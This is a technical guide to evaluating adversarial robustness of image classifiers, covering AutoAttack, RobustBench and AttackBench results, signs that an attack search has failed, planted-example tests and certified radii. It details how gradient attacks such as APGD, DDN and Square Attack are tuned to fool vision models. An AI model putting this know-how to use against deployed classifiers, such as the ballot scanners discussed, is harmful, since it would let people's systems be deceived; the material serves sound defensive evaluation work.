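| 1, 2 | broken | survives | broken |
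| 3, 4 | broken | broken | broken |
| 5, 6 | survives | broken | broken |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | survives | survives | survives |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Each attack alone gives an upper bound of 60%, and together they give 40%. The lower bound is just as valid, because every broken image has an adversarial example. Adding an attack can never raise the bound, and how far the bound falls depends on how many of the same images the attacks break. Two attacks that each leave 60% accuracy could together leave anything from 20% to 60%. Averaging the two accuracies would give 60% and lose the benefit of combining the attacks. Croce and colleagues list averaging over attacks among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

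### AutoAttack

The best-known ready-made combination is AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. It runs them in this order:

1. APGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB in its targeted version, with 100 steps for each of the same nine classes.
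4. Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, so the order affects the computing time but, apart from randomness, not the measured robust accuracy. An image that survives every attack takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, or roughly 8,800 forward and backward passes in total.

Running the attacks in sequence makes their individual strength hard to judge. In a 50-image demonstration by Croce and colleagues, APGD on cross-entropy broke 19 of the 46 images that the model had classified correctly, and APGD on DLR then broke one of the remaining 27. The second attack never ran on the other 19, so its low count doesn't show that it is weak.

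For an ℓ2 evaluation, the user changes only the norm and the radius. Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on all the images, which shows what each one contributes. These are six of their 49 deterministic models:

| Model | Limit | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 91.08% before attack | ℓ2, 0.5 | 74.70% | 72.91% | 73.18% | 83.10% | 72.91% |
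| CIFAR-10, 88.02% before attack | ℓ2, 0.5 | 66.21% | 66.09% | 66.33% | 76.99% | 66.09% |
| ImageNet, 55.3% before attack | ℓ2, 3 | 31.5% | 28.3% | 28.5% | 46.6% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 92.82% before attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

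On all six ℓ2 models tested, targeted APGD alone lowered accuracy as much as all four attacks combined, so the other three broke no image that it had missed. Compared with five runs of APGD on the ordinary DLR loss, targeting specific classes lowered accuracy by a further 0.4 to 2.0 points on the five CIFAR-10 models and 2.6 points on the ImageNet model.

On the ℓ∞ models, the other attacks sometimes mattered a lot. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its output jump as the input changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, while Square Attack came close to the combined result. Across all 49 models, targeted APGD was always less than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, but APGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. An evaluator who doesn't yet know what kind of model they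 are testing has good reason to run all four.

For the one model whose published accuracy AutoAttack did not lower, accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original evaluation, which used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### Random models and a fixed budget

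The standard version of AutoAttack is designed for models that always give the same output for the same input. For randomised models, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each APGD step and use untargeted losses. Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the average loss over 20 forward passes, and it runs for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000. Croce and Hein leave out FAB because its examples lie almost on the decision boundary, where a slight change in the model can undo them. In all nine tests of randomised defences under ℓ∞ limits, this version reduced accuracy below the level reported in the original papers, by more than ten points in seven of them.

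RobustBench still excludes randomised models, models whose gradients are generally zero, and models that run an optimisation loop during inference. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack is reliable on such defences, which need attacks adapted to each case.

AutoAttack's compute budget is also fixed, however hard the model is to attack. On the k-winners-take-all network, running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient-based attacks.

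The warning does not catch every problem. MeanSparse adds an operation to the activations of a network that has already had adversarial training. On RobustBench's ℓ∞ rankings, it appeared to improve three networks until someone ran APGD with a stand-in for the added operation's gradient (BPDA):

| Network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
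| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the apparent gain turned out to be a loss. RobustBench does not mark either CIFAR-10 result as potentially unreliable. Overestimates of two or three points are small compared with the failures of older defences, but they are enough to reverse a ranking. On the original CIFAR-100 network, by contrast, RobustBench records only a 0.01-point improvement from a newer attack.

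### The ℓ2 ranking in 2026

As of February 2026, Croce and colleagues list 20 robust CIFAR-10 models for download with results at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The full ranking has slightly more. These are the top five:

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Robust accuracy, upper bound | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, trained with diffusion-generated images | 95.54% | 84.97% | February 2023 |
| WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 95.51% | 84.33% | June 2024 |
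| WideResNet-28-10, trained with diffusion-generated images | 95.16% | 83.68% | 2023 |
| WideResNet-70-16, trained with extra data | 95.74% | 82.32% | March 2021 |
| WideResNet-70-16, trained with extra data | 94.74% | 80.53% | October 2020 |

The best ℓ2 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests had 72.91% robust accuracy, and the top figure has since risen 12 points to 84.97%. That figure has not changed since February 2023, and no model on the list is newer than June 2024. The list may be missing recent work, so a new model that beats 84.97% is not necessarily the most robust one published.

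### How AttackBench compares implementations

An evaluator who wants to go beyond AutoAttack has to choose among many implementations of the same attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. The paper reports 815 experiments, but the 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet that it describes add up to 650. For ℓ2, it tested 42 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models and nine implementations on four ImageNet models.

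Every attack had a budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. All attacks used their default settings except Carlini–Wagner, whose defaults would usually exceed the budget. A wrapper around the model counted the passes and, once the budget ran out, returned a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the search could go no further. Fixed-radius attacks split their budget among ten radii, starting at 1 for ℓ2, to find the smallest radius at which they succeeded.

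The wrapper also saved the best adversarial example the attack encountered, even if the attack's own code would have returned a worse one. Calling the same library directly may therefore give weaker results than AttackBench reports.

The optimality score compares each attack with the shortest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Let ρ be the model's accuracy before any attack, ρ_a(ε) its accuracy at radius ε under attack a, and ε₀ the smallest radius at which the combination of all attacks leaves no accuracy. The score is

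$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}, \qquad A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

where A_* is the same area for the combination. Cinà and colleagues average ξ over the models and give it as a percentage. (Their printed formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ, but the surrounding text makes clear that they mean accuracy before attack.)

In effect, each correctly classified image contributes ε₀ − d when the attack finds a perturbation of length d below ε₀, and zero otherwise. Suppose the shortest known perturbations for three images have lengths 0.5, 1 and 2, so ε₀ is 2. An attack that finds perturbations of lengths 0.6, 1.4 and 3 gets 1.4 + 0.6 + 0 = 2.0 out of a possible 1.5 + 1 + 0 = 2.5, or 80%. If the shortest known perturbation for the third image instead had length 10, and the attack found nothing shorter, the same results on the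 other two images would give 18.0/18.5, or 97%. One very robust image can therefore make attacks look nearly optimal. Even a score of 100% means only that no other attack in the test did better.

### The same attack in different libraries

The table gives the ℓ2 scores of seven implementations on the five CIFAR-10 models. AdvLib is a library that Rony wrote with another of AttackBench's authors, and ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The basic iterative method (BIM) is essentially PGD without a random start.

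| Implementation | Undefended | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | k-winners-take-all | Adversarial training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD, original | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| BIM, Foolbox | 97.4 | 71.5 | 95.0 | 82.2 | 95.3 | 88.3 |
| FAB, AdvLib | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
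| PGD, TorchAttacks | 93.9 | 68.9 | 77.1 | 80.3 | 94.9 | 83.0 |
| PGD, AdvLib | 78.5 | 19.5 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 29.4 | 54.7 |
| BIM, ART | 34.2 | 13.6 | 0.7 | 40.4 | 23.8 | 22.6 |

DDN and APGD share first place, but neither is best on every model. FAB is close to them on four models but almost useless on the k-winners-take-all network, as it was in Croce and Hein's tests. It eventually found an adversarial example for 98.2% of the images there, but nearly all were much too far from the original images. An evaluator would not see this failure in an average score, but running APGD as well would make up for it.

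The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. BIM scored 88.3 in Foolbox and 22.6 in ART. Even with no limit on the norm, ART's version broke only 95.7% of images, although an attacker could then replace each image with one from another class. On the adversarially trained model, PGD scored 94.9 in TorchAttacks and 29.4 in AdvLib, so a library with good versions of some attacks may have a poor default for another.

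Some of these differences come from settings. ART's APGD uses five random starts by default instead of the original's one, so it runs out of budget before it has tried enough radii. AdvLib's ordinary DDN scored 82.4 on the model with confidence-calibrated training, while a variant labelled NQ, presumably for "no quantisation", scored 98.0. This supports the earlier suspicion that rounding pixel values makes DDN look weaker than it is.

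On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2 and AdvLib's version scored 95.9. Their different default losses, cross-entropy in the original and DLR in AdvLib, may explain the gap, but Cinà and colleagues do not report running both versions with the same loss. Without such a test, the gap can't be attributed to the loss alone, because the original was slightly or clearly ahead on four of the five CIFAR-10 models despite the same difference in defaults.

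Other implementations failed outright. The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes unless every image in the batch starts out misclassified. TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass on each CIFAR-10 model. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, which is that model's ordinary error rate. Its AttackBench score on that model is 66.2, although by the formula an attack that causes no new errors should score zero. Low and middling scores are therefore best read together with the success rate and the number of passes.

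### What the strongest attacks have in common

Nearly all the top attacks in AttackBench normalise the gradient or project it linearly, and none of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size. Cinà and colleagues call these choices "ingredients" of a good attack. There are strong reasons to normalise the gradient, but most of them, such as the shrinking cross-entropy gradient, do not depend on this ranking.

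The ranking shows only a correlation. Attacks that normalise also differ from the others in their loss, starting point and default settings, and the designers of the newer ones could learn from older attacks. Weak attacks often share the same ingredients too. BIM usually uses a fixed step size, yet Foolbox's version came third for ℓ2 on ImageNet, while ART's came last on CIFAR-10. Measuring the effect of a shrinking step would require changing only the step-size schedule of a single attack.

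The score may also favour step sizes that shrink during the attack, because short steps near the boundary help the attack find smaller perturbations, even when these do not change the robust accuracy at the claimed radius.

### A practical choice

For a claim at a single ℓ2 radius, the original AutoAttack code is the best starting point because its results are directly comparable with RobustBench's. DDN from Foolbox or AdvLib, without rounding, is a good minimum-norm attack to add. AdvLib's APGD is convenient for curves over many radii. AdvLib was the only library tested that lets a fixed-radius attack use a different radius for each image, and its APGD took 277 seconds on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, compared with 709 seconds for the original.

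Whatever the library, the evaluator should set the loss, steps, starts and rounding explicitly, and first test the code on a public model with a known result. One of RobustBench's downloadable ℓ2 models has 89.05% accuracy before attack and 66.44% under attack at radius 0.5. If targeted APGD leaves accuracy at 70% on the same test images, the fault is almost certainly in the code or its settings.

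The budgets below are suggestions for a model with a deterministic output and usable gradients. The totals include only the passes on images that survive every attack, assumed to be 70% of the images.

| | Small evaluation | Large evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Fixed-radius attacks | APGD on cross-entropy, then targeted APGD, 100 steps per run | all of AutoAttack, then five more random starts of targeted APGD |
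| Minimum-norm attack | DDN, 1,000 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
| Gradient-free check | Square Attack, 5,000 queries on 200 survivors | 30 further runs of Square Attack on 500 survivors |
| Passes per surviving image, without the separate check | about 4,000 | about 20,000 |
| Total passes | about 4 million | about 210 million |

With robust accuracy near 70%, the sampling error at 95% confidence is about ±2.8 points on 1,000 images and ±0.9 points on 10,000. A small evaluation therefore can't separate two models that differ by one point unless it compares them on the same images. If Square Attack breaks even a few images that the gradient-based attacks missed, the remaining computation is better used to repair the gradient than to run more restarts.

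## Reading the results for signs of a failed search

A failed search often shows in the attack's results, for example as accuracy that rises with the radius or a loss that never changes. The checks in this section are ordered roughly from least to most work. Some need only the numbers in a published table, while the most demanding one requires building a new classifier for every test image.

### Accuracy against radius

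True robust accuracy never rises as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack has failed at the larger radius on some inputs for which it had already found adversarial examples at the smaller one.

Totals can hide such misses. Suppose an attack breaks 30 of 100 images at radius 0.5 and 45 at radius 1, but six of the first 30 survive at radius 1. Accuracy falls from 70% to 55%, as it should, but the attack missed those six images at radius 1. At least 51 images are breakable at that radius, and the final result should count all of them as broken. The evaluator should look for images like these six before merging the results, because the merged results no longer show which ones the attack missed.

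A sweep over eight radii on 200 images, with 100 steps each, takes 160,000 forward passes and 160,000 backward passes. Minimum-norm attacks give a curve from a single run, but each point on it is just the number of images whose perturbation is longer than ε, so the curve can't rise as ε grows. Checking for a rise therefore works only for attacks that search each radius separately.

### Limits that hold for every model

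A perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most 0.5√d can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust at that radius on more than one class. The radius is 14 on MNIST, 27.7 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet. On a balanced test set with ten classes, robust accuracy at that radius is at most 10%. At twice the radius, a perturbation can turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy must be zero unless the model always gives the same answer.

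Carlini and colleagues report that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9. At radius 9, an attacker can therefore replace more than half of the digits with an image of a different digit. The attack succeeds if the model classifies the replacement correctly, because that label is wrong for the original.

Half the distance between two images gives a tighter limit, because the picture halfway between them is in both balls and can have only one class. To turn this into a bound on robust accuracy, one can look for pairs of test images with different labels that are at most 2ε apart, using each image in only one pair. At least one image in each pair is not robust at ε, so with M pairs among n images

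$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) \le 1 - \frac{M}{n}$$

If two test images have different labels and lie within 2ε of each other in ℓ2 distance, a perturbation of size ε can move both to their midpoint, so no classifier can be robust on both. If 1,000 test images contain 300 such pairs with no image in common, robust accuracy can't exceed 70%. This limit depends only on the dataset and ε, and a higher reported figure proves that the attack missed adversarial examples.

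Accuracy that stays constant beyond the radius where the true label changes is a bad result even if the attack is sound. The model may meet the formal definition of robustness on some images, but it is giving the old label to images that now show something else. A flat curve at smaller radii does not violate these limits. For example, the CIFAR-10 plateau near 33% began at radius 1, where only a stronger attack could show that the search had failed.

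### Ballot scanners that seemed to resist any change

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied networks that classify small greyscale images of ballot bubbles as marked or blank. For each network, they ran APGD on 1,000 correctly classified images, half from each class, under ℓ∞ limits of up to 255/255. At that limit every pixel can take any value, so the attacker can replace a blank bubble with a marked one, and robust accuracy must be zero.

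The table shows accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and with the margin loss. The training set contained either only clear bubbles or both clear bubbles and ambiguous marks.

| Network and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, with ambiguous marks | cross-entropy | 100% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | margin | 100% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
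| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | margin | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

When APGD used cross-entropy, all four networks kept some accuracy at a perturbation limit of 255/255. On three of them, accuracy also rose at some point as the limit grew, though by only 0.2 points on the small network. With the margin loss, accuracy was zero at 255/255 on all four networks and never rose as the limit grew. On ResNet-20, a single-step attack, plain PGD and PGD with momentum also left accuracy above zero at 255/255 when they used cross-entropy, so the problem was not specific to APGD.

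These networks had no defence, but ordinary training had made them so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanished. For one ambiguous mark, ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and the probability of the wrong class rounded to zero. Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to see gradient masking in undefended classifiers, although Lee and Chandrakasan had found vanishing losses in ordinarily trained networks in 2020.

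In a separate test with PGD, the small network in the table had a first gradient of exactly zero on 498 of 500 marked bubbles and on none of the blank ones, which fits the plateau at about 50%. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles had a first gradient of exactly zero on all 1,000 images, and its accuracy stayed at 100% at every limit. When a curve levels off at the share of one class, it is worth checking which class the surviving images belong to.

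The count did not include VGG-16. That model's rise from 0% to 45.3% may come from APGD's first step, which is twice the limit. At 255/255, that step turns almost every pixel fully black or white, and the search may land where the gradient is useless.

### Inside a single run

The attack can record the loss, the margin and the gradient norm at every step with almost no extra computation. In a sound run, the loss mostly climbs, fast at first and then more slowly. If it keeps jumping up and down, Carlini and colleagues suggest a smaller step size. If it is still climbing at the end, the run was too short. Carlini and colleagues mention a case in which gradient descent needed a million steps.

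If the loss is flat from the first step, usually the gradient is zero or the code isn't applying the step. The loss can also rise without the margin falling, for instance when maximizing cross-entropy raises the scores of several rival classes but none overtakes the correct one. The attack is then optimizing the wrong objective, and the margin loss is the obvious replacement.

Counting exact zeros finds only the worst cases, because rounding can distort the direction of the cross-entropy gradient well before the gradient becomes exactly zero. With one more backward pass, the evaluator can compute the gradient of the margin at the same image and take the cosine between the two gradients. They should be nearly parallel when one incorrect class has a much higher logit than the other incorrect classes, so a low cosine on such an image suggests rounding error.

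### Comparing the gradient with a measured slope

One can also test the gradient by moving the image slightly and measuring how the loss changes. For a direction v of length 1 and a small distance η, a correct gradient g should satisfy

$$\frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta} \;\approx\; g \cdot v$$

*DRIFT*, a 2025 defence that passes ImageNet images through randomly chosen filters, reports such a check. The check used ten random directions per image and three values of η between 0.01 and 0.0001. The median gradient length was 1.67, and the median difference between the two sides of the formula was between 0.005 and 0.008. The paper concludes that the gradients are informative and unmasked.

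The typical error was larger than the typical slope the gradient was supposed to predict, so a gradient of all zeros might have matched the measurements about as well. The slopes are small because a random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, which makes g·v typically about ‖g‖₂/√d. For ordinary ImageNet inputs of 150,528 values, that is 1.67/388 = 0.0043, with a median absolute value of about 0.003.

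The gradient's own direction is a much better test. With v = g/‖g‖₂, the right-hand side equals ‖g‖₂, here 1.67, so an error of 0.005 would be only 0.3% of it. The ratio of the measured slope to ‖g‖₂ should be close to 1 for small η. If the ratio is close to 1 at η = 0.001 but near zero or negative at the attack's step size, the gradient is correct but the steps are too long.

*DRIFT* also plots the loss on a small square around an image and finds a smooth, almost flat surface. The square extends only 3/255, or about 0.012, along each of two unit directions, while the paper's ℓ2 attacks use radii of up to 3. Most differentiable networks would probably look smooth over such a short distance.

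Even a good finite-difference test can't detect a gradient that is correct but useless. In the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the gradient for a black pixel is zero, and so is the measured slope until the step η reaches the filter's threshold of about 0.3. To find such thresholds, the evaluator has to change single pixels by much more, such as 0.4.

### Attacks that should do worse

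An iterative attack can change direction as the gradient of the loss changes, so it should beat a single-step attack with the same loss and radius. If one long step fools the model on images where 100 short steps fail, the short steps may be too short or may be following local noise. Gradient-based attacks should also beat gradient-free ones. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two image by image and looking for what the exceptions have in common.

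Random search is the weakest attack to compare with PGD. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying it on about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples each, starting far from the original image and moving closer after every success. If random search finds an adversarial example within the radius for an image where PGD found none, PGD has clearly failed.

A failed random search is very weak evidence of robustness under an ℓ2 limit. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance D. A random perturbation of length ε moves the input perpendicular to the boundary by an amount with standard deviation ε/√d, so it succeeds with probability about Φ(−D√d/ε), where Φ is the normal distribution function from the noise test. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, we would expect at least one success in 300,000 samples only if D is 0.04 or less. Random search would almost certainly miss an error at distance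 0.1, which any working gradient attack should find easily.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into six indicators that a program can compute. Each indicator tests for one fault and comes with its own fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | Use the logits, or a stand-in gradient (BPDA) |
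| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% very close to the image | Average gradients over random draws (EOT) |
| Silent success | The search passed an adversarial example but returned a correctly classified image | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | Change the step size or add steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
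| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

To measure instability, they draw s = 100 points near x and compare their losses L₁, …, L_s with the loss L₀ at x:

$$V(x) = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

V averaged at least 0.4 for the two models with noisy losses and at most about 0.03 for the others, so the exact threshold hardly matters. Anyone implementing V should choose the sampling distance deliberately, because the written definition and the pseudocode differ. The definition draws points from an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.001, while the pseudocode moves every pixel by up to 0.0005, which on CIFAR-10 gives a typical ℓ2 norm of 0.016.

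The convergence indicator tracks the best loss so far and divides its improvement over the last ten steps by its improvement over the whole run. On a ten-step run, any improvement makes this ratio 1 and triggers the indicator. If the gradient is zero, the loss never changes and the indicator doesn't trigger. For this reason, Pintor and colleagues check the gradient and the stability of the loss on ten images before attacking the full set. They run the unlimited attack last, also on ten images.

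They then repeated flawed evaluations of seven defences under ℓ∞ limits, using 100 images for each:

| Defence | Indicators triggered | Original accuracy | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
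| Diverse ensemble | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes in the decision | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | unavailable gradients, then transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

No indicator triggered for an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy or for an adversarially trained one with 48%. On the k-winners-take-all network, two indicators still triggered after the repairs, so its robust accuracy may be even lower than 9%.

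The unlimited attack is harder to interpret. In principle it must succeed, since it can replace the image with one from another class. If a library attack fails this test on an undefended network, it probably has a bug. But when Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a limit on six published defences, it failed on at least two of ten images for each. They conclude that all six robustness claims are unreliable. That seems too strong, because one of the models was trained with a method that other researchers cite as an example of adversarial training that has held up.

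A search can fail at a huge radius and still work at the claimed one. A radius of 55.4, large enough to cover every CIFAR-10 image, would give APGD a first ℓ2 step of about 111 and push most pixels to black or white. A better test removes the limit but keeps the original evaluation's step size, and runs enough steps to move beyond the original radius.

### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks look for known faults. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead measure whether an attack can find an adversarial example that certainly exists. They keep all of the defended network except its last layer and train a new last layer for each test image x:

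1. Draw many random images within a distance ξε of x, where ξ is less than 1, and label them 0, along with x itself.
2. Draw one or more images at distance exactly ε and label them 1.
3. Run all of them through the network up to its last layer and record the resulting features.
4. Train a linear classifier on these features to separate the two labels perfectly. Skip the image if this is impossible.
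5. Scale the new classifier's weights so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones.
6. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from x.

Every image labelled 1 is an adversarial example within the radius, so a sound attack should succeed. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also run a random attack with about the same number of queries. If random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative.

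They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, all under ℓ∞ limits and all known to be flawed by the end of the study. Eleven of the evaluations failed. One attack scored only 0.04, and its code let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. Another attack, which ignored the defence's detector, scored 0.26 when the adversarial example had to escape the detector and 0.63 when it had to trigger it. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

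Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack used the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected images the model had misclassified. The test can't catch this because the new classifier always classifies x correctly. In the other evaluation, random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

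A low score doesn't measure how wrong the reported accuracy is. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95, even though they broke the defences. Since every original evaluation in the study was flawed, the results don't show how often a sound evaluation would fail.

Evaluators can adjust the test's difficulty, mainly by changing how close the new decision boundary is to the planted image. One defence kept 32.32% accuracy under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the test got harder, the scores of PGD and APGD fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0, which correctly placed FAB above the other two. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. Because evaluators have a lot of freedom in setting the difficulty, they should always report the random attack's score beside that of the attack being tested.

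The test should carry over to ℓ2 with a few changes. Clipping to [0,1] shortens random perturbations, so the planted ones need rescaling to length ε afterwards. A random point in an ℓ2 ball is almost always near its surface, where the planted images also are. If the new classifier learns to recognise the length of a perturbation instead of its direction, almost any random point will fool it, and this will be visible in the random attack's score. The new classifier has only two classes, so attacks that use DLR need the margin loss instead.

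### When every check passes

A lack of warning signs doesn't prove that gradients are sound, though researchers often treat it as proof. *Adversarial Concurrent Training* (2020) reports that its CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 81.47% at the smallest radius to 0% at the largest, and concludes that the model doesn't mask its gradients. Such a curve rules out a complete failure of the search, but accuracy could still be greatly overestimated at the radius that matters. On the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, accuracy under ℓ2 PGD with 100 starts also fell steadily as the radius grew, but at radius 2 it was more than 57 points too high.

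*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects to the common use of five typical signs of gradient obfuscation as a sufficient test. It presents a defence that passes the test even though its robustness comes mainly from obfuscated gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls such checks crude because they give no insight into the shape of the loss, and instead treats masking as a matter of degree. Carlini and colleagues describe their own checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. The planted-example test is stronger, but it passed two of 13 flawed evaluations. At that rate, if half of all new evaluations were flawed and every sound one passed, about 13% of those that passed would be flawed.

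Kang and Baek (2026) used the same reasoning in *Fluently Lying*, where they attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which send only on-off signals. They measured damage by mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 for finding and labelling objects. Ten steps of PGD lowered the score from 0.528 to 0.042, but 100 steps of APGD, a stronger attack, lowered it only to 0.056. A stronger attack that does less damage is a typical sign of masking. Kang and Baek reject that explanation, partly because attacks transferred from other models had no effect. On a masked model, transferred attacks often do more damage than direct ones.

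A failed transfer attack is weak evidence, and the evaluation did not include query-based attacks or the full AutoAttack. The reversal has simpler explanations. The attacks minimised the detector's total confidence, not its precision, so a better optimiser may remove more detections without making the remaining ones less accurate. The difference of 0.014 is also smaller than the variation between runs on unaltered images, which was as high as 0.03. Comparing the final losses of the two attacks would help, since APGD should have reached the lower one. The explanation matters little here because both attacks succeeded, but in a paper that claimed robustness, the same argument would leave open whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak.

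### From sign to next step

| Sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises with the radius, or an image broken at a small radius survives at a larger one | Steps too long for the larger ball, or no usable gradient far from the image | Try the margin loss and shorter first steps, then merge the successes |
| Accuracy exceeds the grey-image or class-distance limit | Faulty code or masked gradients | Run the code on an undefended model, then count zero gradients |
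| Accuracy levels off at the share of one class | No usable gradient for that class | Sort the survivors by class and switch to the margin loss |
| Loss is flat from the first step | Saturated softmax or an operation without a derivative | Attack the logits, or use BPDA |
| Loss jumps up and down | Steps too long, or a random model | Shrink the step, or average gradients with EOT |
| Loss is still climbing at the end, or doubling the steps breaks more images | Too few steps | Lengthen the run before adding restarts |
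| Loss climbs but the margin doesn't fall | The loss rewards something other than an error | Use the margin loss or target single classes |
| Measured slope along the gradient differs from the gradient's length | Rounding error, randomness or a poor stand-in | Repeat in 64-bit arithmetic with the randomness fixed |
| A single-step, random or gradient-free attack breaks images that PGD misses | Masked gradients or badly tuned PGD | Retune PGD, then repair or replace the gradient |
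| The attack misses planted examples | The attack is too weak for this network | Improve it, then repeat both the test and the evaluation |

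## Proving that no adversarial example exists within a radius

Even an attack that passes every check gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a lower bound requires a certificate. One can certify an ℓ2 radius by bounding how fast the model's logits change, by taking a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the image, or by analyzing the network's structure with a solver. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the first two methods currently give the best results for ℓ2.

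Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the model misclassifies an image, the certificate proves only that the model gives the same wrong answer within the certified radius. Certified accuracy at ε therefore counts only the images that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε.

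### A safe radius from the margin

Suppose each logit changes by at most L when the image moves a distance of 1. Moving the image by ε can lower the correct logit by at most Lε and raise a rival's by at most Lε, so the margin m between them falls by at most 2Lε. The prediction can't change if ε is below m/(2L).

A larger radius is available if L limits the whole vector of logits, so that

$$\|z(x') - z(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2$$

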